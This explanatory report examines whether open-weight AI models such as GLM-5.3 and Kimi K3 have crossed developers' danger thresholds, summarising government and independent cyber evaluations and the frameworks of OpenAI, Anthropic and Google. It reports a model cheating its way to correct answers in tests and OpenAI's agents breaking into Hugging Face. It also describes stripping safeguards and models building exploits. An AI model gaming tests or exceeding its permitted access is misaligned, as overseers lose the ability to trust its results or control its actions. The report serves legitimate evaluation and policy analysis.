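# Have open-weight AI agents crossed danger thresholds? What government and independent tests found

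## The models, the testers and the meaning of a danger threshold

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release their leading models this way. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are mostly closed, which means users can reach them only through services the developer controls.

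Since 2025, government institutes in the United States and Britain, the non-profit METR, university researchers and a few companies have tested whether open-weight models can break into computer systems, work for long stretches without supervision and carry out AI research, all abilities that could do serious harm. The leading developers of closed models have published policies that set the levels of these abilities at which they must tighten their protections. Whether a model that anyone can download has reached one of those levels is in dispute. The answer matters more than it would for a closed model, because nobody can withdraw a file that other people have already copied.

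### Weights, agents and scaffolds

A model's weights are a set of large files. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, offers the weights of its model *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers downloaded the previous version, GLM-5.2, from the same site and ran it on their own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. They needed data-center processors to run it, but these can be rented. Any other user can do the same, and can also remove the model's safety training, share copies and run it on private machines, which worries critics of open models, according to The Decoder.

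Such models are not strictly open-source, though many writers call them that. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term for models whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available to the public, and the developers of the models discussed here do not release their training data. Open weights can also come with conditions. Moonshot AI attached a custom license to its Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. Such a license gives the developer grounds for complaint if someone breaks its terms, but it does not prevent anyone from running the model.

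An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. In one test, "The Last Ones", the agent attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this.

A model alone can only produce text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with a plain scaffold called ReAct, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. It also capped the amount of text the model could process on each task (CAISI, 2026). An agent's score is therefore the score of a model and a scaffold together.

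Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's best performance. It includes choices as small as the wording of a prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out a short instruction, recommended by Z.ai, on how to lay out the answer. So when a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the tester has not managed to elicit it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

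Safeguards are measures against misuse. Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 therefore gets its refusal training but can use the model without the developer's monitoring. CAISI (2026) notes in its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests that users who host the model themselves can also get around its refusals.

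### What a danger threshold is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which protections. A danger threshold is a capability level at which the policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level named "High". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* paraphrases that level, for cyber attack, as covering models that could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about).

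A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer must take specified measures. Reaching it does not mean that the model has harmed anyone, or that it will. For closed models, OpenAI's measures include access controls, monitoring, and detection systems that block or reroute unsafe activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Almost all of these depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Once the weights are public, users can run the model themselves, so a threshold written for a closed model still describes a capability, but most of the measures attached to it no longer work.

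Government testers generally do not set out to apply the companies' thresholds. CAISI's stated aims in its GLM-5.2 report are to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier American and Chinese models. They do not include deciding whether the model meets OpenAI's "High" level or any other company's threshold. Readers who want to know that have to judge it from the test results, and most of the disagreement arises at that step.

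### Who does the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The assessments of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 all appeared under the name CAISI.

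CAISI has two jobs that bear on open-weight models. First, it is the American AI industry's main point of contact for government testing, and it examines closed models before their public release under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new or renewed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Second, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI has no agreements covering these models and does not need any once the weights are public.

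The Action Plan has influenced how the evaluations are presented. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for the first of them, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". His statement does not affect the scores. But CAISI is instructed to measure Chinese models against American ones, so it naturally reports the gap between them, which is a different measurement from how far a model is from a danger threshold.

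Its independence has since come into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An Albanian account of the same Associated Press story, *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports critics' fears that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. The White House may have been involved before the summer's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that, about six months before October 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center.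 Outsiders can partly check the center's results on open-weight models, because the weights and several of the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are public, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun those benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body founded in 2023 to inform ministers and officials about what advanced AI can do. It studies cyber attack, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of human control, and the strength of safeguards. Its methods include automatically graded question sets, cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks, such as The Last Ones), and studies with human volunteers. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot repeat those tests as they could a public benchmark.

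UK AISI was late to publish on open-weight models. It had tested some internally in 2025, according to its first public analysis of how far such models trail closed ones in cyber ability. A former US diplomat complains in Just Security that until 2026 AISI had published only on American systems, and that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own. It is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff run an evaluation. They first try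 the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, around 1,000 runs in all, and check the runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

To test an unreleased closed model, METR has to arrange access with the developer. With an open-weight model, the difficulty is finding a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since METR's tasks are private and would lose their value if they leaked into training sets. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. For example, its update log shows four additions of open-weight models during 2025 and none between December 2025 and May 2026, although Chinese developers were active in that period.

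University researchers work with the downloaded weights, which are available to everyone, so they don't need permission to test the models. Some test models against proposed red lines such as self-replication, where an agent copies itself to another machine and runs there. Others build tests that governments also use. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Both UK AISI / CAISI and Anthropic have used it.

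Companies also test open-weight models. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined GLM-5.3 in isolated environments, using automated benchmarks and sessions with human researchers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. It also has inside knowledge of its own models, so it can compare them with GLM-5.3 in a way few others can. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes 13 attack scenarios that Irregular, a private security-testing firm, designed and ran on GLM-5.3.

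### Before and after release

Government testers often get access to a closed model before the public does. The American and British institutes ran joint pre-deployment tests before either dropped "Safety" from its name, and the 2026 agreements continue the practice. If such a test finds something alarming, the developer can delay the launch or add protections.

Testers usually evaluate open-weight models after their release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025; CAISI evaluated it later that month and published the results on December 12. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and published a summary on July 17, when the weights had been available for a month. Publication can come much later. A former diplomat writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results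 stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models on September 30.

In the summer of 2026, two developers delayed publishing a model's weights, which gave testers time to assess the model first. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published a joint preliminary assessment on July 23, but ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both delays were voluntary, and both were shorter than the time CAISI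 had taken to assess GLM-5.2.

### The models

The table lists the open-weight models whose tests matter most to the dispute, in order of release. Each tester named ran at least some tests on the model, either as a full evaluation or only to compare it with another model.

| Model | Developer | Release | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | METR |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 (revised version, R1-0528, in May) | METR, CAISI |
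| Qwen, several versions | Alibaba | 2024 and 2025 | METR, academic groups |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | METR, CAISI |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | CAISI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 6, 2025 | CAISI, METR |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | CAISI, UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 16, 2026 | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 16, 2026 (weights due by July 27) | UK AISI / CAISI, jointly |
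| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 14, 2026 (weights due two weeks later) | Anthropic, Irregular |

Only gpt-oss-120b comes from a company that publishes a safety framework with thresholds like those described above and keeps its strongest models closed. The other models are all Chinese.

Z.ai's GLM models are less famous than DeepSeek's, but the case that open-weight models have crossed a danger threshold for cyber attacks depends more on them than on any other family. UK AISI called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of its testing, and CAISI said it probably was. Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Help Net Security reports that Irregular described its results as the strongest the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from post-training, the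 further training a model receives after learning from its initial mass of text. The company adds that cyber ability grew faster during that stage than it had expected.

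## Four answers to whether a threshold has been crossed

People who accept the same test results disagree about what follows from them. Some conclude that no open-weight model has crossed a danger threshold, because the best closed models remain ahead. Anthropic holds that one has, at least in cyber attack. The testers' own caveats are a reason to say that nobody can tell yet. Many supporters of open release would rather ask how much a release adds to what attackers could already do, and how much it helps the people defending against them.

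### Not yet

One answer is that open-weight models must still be below the danger thresholds, because they are less capable than the best closed models, and those have only just reached the thresholds, if they have reached them at all. The main premise is that open-weight models lag behind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that claim about DeepSeek in the context of national competition. When CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, he said it showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", according to NIST.

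OpenAI reached the same conclusion more directly for its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. When it released the model in August 2025, it reported that gpt-oss fell short of the "High" level even after OpenAI's staff had trained it for misuse. That result does not depend on any gap between models, but it covers only gpt-oss.

The best evidence on this side is that open-weight models still trail closed ones. On September 17, 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.3, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, about four months behind the American frontier on its combined cyber benchmarks, as Kumari reports. Closed models also lead in general ability. They held the top eight places on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Some people expect the gap to last. Pukar Hamal, who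 runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

But a model can be behind the closed frontier and still be over a threshold. If a closed model crosses one in April and open-weight models are four months behind, they will cross it in August. The argument that the gap keeps open-weight models below a threshold was fairly strong in 2025, when they trailed by six to ten months in UK AISI's cyber tests. By the summer of 2026 the gap was four to seven months, The Decoder reports, and closed models were much more capable than a year earlier. OpenAI's leaders had also become more concerned by then. In August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity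 Gains*.

### Already, at least in cyber attack

Anthropic's case starts with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from beginning to end without human help. Because Anthropic expected this ability to make damaging attacks much easier, it gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

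Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this head start is over. GLM-5.3 is also strong at building exploits from start to finish. Anyone can download it, and simple techniques get around its safeguards. They conclude that models like the one Anthropic held back "have now arrived". Their best evidence is a near tie on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, where GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56.

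Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, was considering a stock market listing when it published the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. It gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous, which is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Anthropic says its findings on capability broadly match those of CAISI, which has no model to sell. Z.ai's own conduct also supports those findings, since it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios reported in August.

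Both sides of the dispute therefore cite CAISI's finding, and they can do so without contradiction. Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 came out, so a model four months behind the frontier could be roughly level with it. The two sides disagree about whether being level with Mythos Preview amounts to crossing a danger threshold. Anthropic's yardstick here is a model it chose to restrict, and a written threshold may require something else.

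Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* places the danger one model earlier and for a different reason. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so an agent can be dangerous without excelling at the hardest one. With a model like GLM-5.2 running privately, a few attackers could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, checking on them only occasionally. If Saxe is right, a threshold based on new exploits is too high. But this is a forecast of how criminals will organize themselves, which benchmark scores cannot confirm.

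### The published tests cannot tell

To show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a tester must use tasks that match the threshold's wording and seriously try to get the model's best performance on them. Without both, the answer is "unknown". People who take this position can cite testers' own statements.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is their best example, since CAISI described the findings as "preliminary evaluations on a small set" of benchmarks. UK AISI also gave cautions about its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had not tuned the models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Unlike most real targets, its simulated networks had no active defenders. When an agent stalled partway through a long attack, UK AISI could not tell whether the agent lacked hacking skill or had failed to keep to a plan.

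Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 raise a different doubt. Help Net Security reports that the model got some of its correct answers by cheating. A score that includes those answers overstates what the model can do.

These caveats weaken "not yet" and "already" to different degrees. Light elicitation is a reason to distrust a low score, but it hardly casts doubt on a demonstrated success, because no tester can get a working exploit out of a model that is unable to write one. Cheating and undefended networks inflate high scores, but they do little to explain away the discovery of a previously unknown flaw in real software, and Anthropic's researchers say that GLM-5.3 found several in a browser. Anyone who still wants to suspend judgment has to argue that finding such flaws is not what the threshold describes.

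### The wrong question

The harm from releasing a model depends on its abilities, what attackers could already do, and how well defenders respond. Releasing a model that stays below a threshold could therefore add more harm than releasing one that crosses it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search, and they propose six steps for measuring it. An analyst first specifies who would attack whom, and how. The analyst then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and, third, what defenses exist. The fourth step is to gather evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, and the fifth is to judge how hard it would be to defend against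 that added risk. The last is to state the assumptions and the uncertainty. The same steps appear in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University.

Applying the steps to GLM-5.3 shows how much evidence is missing. The threat might be a criminal group without its own exploit developer. Without GLM-5.3, the group could hire a developer, buy an exploit or use another model, and its targets would have whatever protection their software updates provide. The published tests mainly concern what the model adds, and they cover only part of that. They show that it can write exploits in a laboratory, but not how many additional attacks it will cause.

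Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyber attack, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. They gave automated searching for software flaws as a case where past experience with digital technology suggests that the added risk is low. Their co-authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which have a stake in open release, but the paper's date matters more. In February 2024 a leading open model was Llama 2, and a judgment about the models of that time is weak evidence about an agent that builds browser exploits. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defenses developed, and their method has held up better than their judgment that the added risk was low.

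The other half of the argument concerns the benefits of open models, some of which are political or economic. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, thinks the clearest case for open models is that they can prevent a concentration of power. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wants American companies to release more of them, which would also benefit Nvidia because its chips run them. A more concrete claim, about cybersecurity, is that people protecting a network can download and use the same model as the people attacking it.

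Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a cybersecurity company, won a three-month contest to find flaws in networks run by government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. An AI-generated summary at the top of the article attributes the win to Z.ai's open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems. A model that runs on a company's own machines suits this work because the company does not have to send sensitive data to anyone else, an advantage Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out.

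Both cases show that defenders can do serious work with open-weight models, but not that they would have done worse with a closed one. Anthropic can point to Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with a closed model while attackers had no access to it. The drawback is that Anthropic decides which defenders to trust with the model, and the rest have to wait for access.

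In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applied the marginal-risk argument to GLM-5.3, which he accepted had reached the level of Claude Mythos. More than a month after the model's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed as a result. He argued that if Mythos itself had leaked, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He also noted that events could disprove predictions of severe harm from current open-weight models.

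HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026) describes what followed, which security people called "Black October", as a concentrated run of incidents, critical vulnerabilities and disclosures. These included two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites, that may affect versions more than 20 years old. On October 30, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period that would be expensive and turbulent. He still thinks an exploit is only one step toward harm. Epoch AI, a research organization, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

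Black October does not settle the argument. A flood of disclosures could mean that defenders are finally fixing old flaws, that attackers are finding them too, or both. It also does not show whether the models involved were open or closed. Still, Lambert answered the alarm by arguing that little had changed, and that claim is harder to make after October.

A weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on the choice of baseline. Axios noted in June 2026 that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. A new release adds little to what those skilled researchers can do, but the worry is about people who lack their skills. The baseline also rises with every release, while a fixed threshold stays the same. Once GLM-5.2 is public, GLM-5.3 adds only the difference between the two, and a series of small additions could add up to a level of risk that nobody would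 have accepted in one step.

Some argue that the risk no longer depends on any single decision to release a model. A writer in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put more of their effort into securing government and private computer systems. That advice would apply whether or not GLM-5.3 has crossed a danger threshold.

### Where the answers part

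Much of the dispute depends on what a threshold requires. GLM-5.3 is a strong candidate for crossing one that requires only help with complex intrusions, but a handful of browser exploits may not be enough if the threshold is reliable attacks on well-defended networks. The wording also affects which tests count, since skill at hacking is weak evidence that a model can carry out AI research unaided.

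People who say "not yet" also need to be confident that the tests found the limit of what the models can do. That matters less for Anthropic's side, but it has to say whether safeguards count. GLM-5.3 refuses most openly harmful requests as Z.ai released it, but altered copies with the refusals removed appeared within days. A developer rating the risk has to decide whether to rate the released model or the altered copies.

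That leaves the comparison with Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have restricted that model as a precaution, before it was sure the model had crossed any threshold. If so, GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview exactly and still not have crossed one.

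## What the developers' thresholds say and whom they bind

Anthropic seems to have had no written threshold for cyber attack when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend), but none for cyber attack. The changelog records no removal of one since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. Matching Mythos Preview therefore cannot mean crossing an Anthropic cyber threshold. A claim that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold for cyber attack has to rely on another developer's, most obviously OpenAI's or Google's.

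### The thresholds for cyber attack

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

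Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model is High in cyber attack if it removes bottlenecks that now limit how far attackers can scale up. For example, it might automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if, using tools but with no human intervention, it can build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

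Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, each describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

Google's threshold does not specify a task that the model has to perform. To apply it, a tester would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how well the defenders would cope. A count of working exploits provides only part of that information. OpenAI's wording is easier to compare with test results because it describes things a model either can or cannot do.

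Google and OpenAI both use baselines that stay fixed as new models come out. Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI chooses which risks to track by asking what attackers could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. The tenth model to automate a break-in therefore crosses the threshold just as the first did, which may not happen under the moving baseline used for marginal risk.

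### How OpenAI decides that a model is High

Both of OpenAI's examples of the High level in cyber involve automation. Press summaries make the level sound easier to reach, such as Infosecurity Magazine's description of it as covering models that could help with complex intrusions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects to the focus on automation because models could make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. It also calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high.

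OpenAI has some room to meet the objection, since it offers automation as only one example of removing a bottleneck. The High level also does not require new exploits. Saxe's forecast of criminals managing teams of hacking agents is close to OpenAI's description of automated operations. His complaint that thresholds focus too much on the hardest hacking tasks applies more to Critical than to High.

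The vague wording is hard to apply to published results. OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened", so people can disagree about whether a simulated network with no active defenders qualifies. OpenAI's second example requires a model to both discover and exploit flaws, but ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to attack, so a good score is evidence only of exploitation.

To rate a model, OpenAI starts with automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold, but does not publish them in the framework. If the results are unclear, it can order a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts or an evaluation by an outside organization. The tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI calls for the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost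 never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the model (training it further).

OpenAI treats even a result obtained this way as only a lower bound on the model's capability, because scaffolds keep improving after the test. The rating is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so OpenAI can rate a model High without it reaching any particular score, and may discount a high score if the test was flawed.

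The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for more evidence, and then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision about release and can make it without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, shows both committees still in place and adds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Outside experts can test models and give advice but have no vote.

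A High rating in cyber requires OpenAI to protect the weights against theft and to have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. OpenAI must also guard against misaligned behavior before its own staff use the model on a large scale. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

### AI research, autonomy and weapons

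The thresholds for AI research are harder to apply to other companies' models, because all three developers define them partly by what happens inside their own organizations.

| Developer and level | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
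| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or help to double the pace of AI progress |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Have been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google, automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |

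Anthropic defines doubling the pace as fitting two years of progress into one. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

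The pace has to be double what Anthropic would have expected, and also double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase. In July 2026 Anthropic said that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed down, however much work the tools are doing.

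An outside tester can score Kimi K3 on research tasks, but would find it much harder to show from that score that the model could replace Anthropic's research staff. No test score can show that anyone has used the model to speed up AI progress. Google accepts this limit for its own models and says it may rely on information about its own progress as well as on tests. A strong result on research tasks can therefore be a warning that an open-weight model is getting closer to these thresholds, but showing that it has crossed one would take far more evidence.

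The developers set even fewer thresholds for autonomy. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy and self-replication as research categories, which means it studies them but has set no High or Critical level for them. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that called for more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities in question did not warrant its stricter safeguards. Its current list of thresholds does not include autonomous replication. Google has a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if, without further precautions, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

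Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as an agent working inside a major AI company. The same open-weight model could therefore meet the threshold in one setting and not in another. If an agent copies itself to a second machine in a laboratory, that alone does not cross any of these three companies' thresholds.

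The chemical and biological levels are more alike. OpenAI's High level and the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds both concern people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. Anthropic's upper threshold covers a model that can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Google's threshold, which also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm.

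### Which closed models reached a level

Most of the ratings that matter to the dispute are OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The table also includes Mythos Preview, which has no such rating but is often discussed as if it did.

| Date | Model | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High, biological | OpenAI rated it High, having warned of the risk in June |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Precaution |
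| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No cyber level in Anthropic's policy | Anthropic restricted access by its own decision |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra, before release | Possibly Critical, cyber | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | OpenAI concluded that it met the threshold |
| Before November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Cyber | High, cyber | OpenAI's classification |
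| November 5, 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical, cyber | OpenAI's classification at release |

OpenAI had decided to err on the side of caution before most of these releases. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into systems to find hidden strings, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents as a precaution.

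A precautionary rating means that the developer could not show that the model was below the threshold. That is a good reason to add safeguards, because a developer that waits for proof may not get it until an attacker uses the model. But the rating is weaker evidence that the model has the ability. This matters when comparing an open-weight model with GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI never claimed to have demonstrated High ability in that model.

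Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that OpenAI's models before Astra were at High in cyber, not Critical. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after new tests and expert assessments of Astra, it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the threshold as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's framework is slightly stricter because it requires exploits of all severity levels and no human intervention.

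OpenAI acted on the August warning before confirming it. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company applied its strictest security controls to work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued, but many other tasks stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It also halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in a separate incident in July. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to revise its rules before any model reached Critical, but on August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, it was still promising to do so.

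OpenAI published more concrete evidence for GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives the company's figures: 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers are large for software that experts have examined for decades. But OpenAI's researchers used the model to find the Firefox flaws, and it "helped" to develop the Linux exploits, so the figures alone do not show how much the model could have done without the researchers.

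### What the policies say about releasing weights

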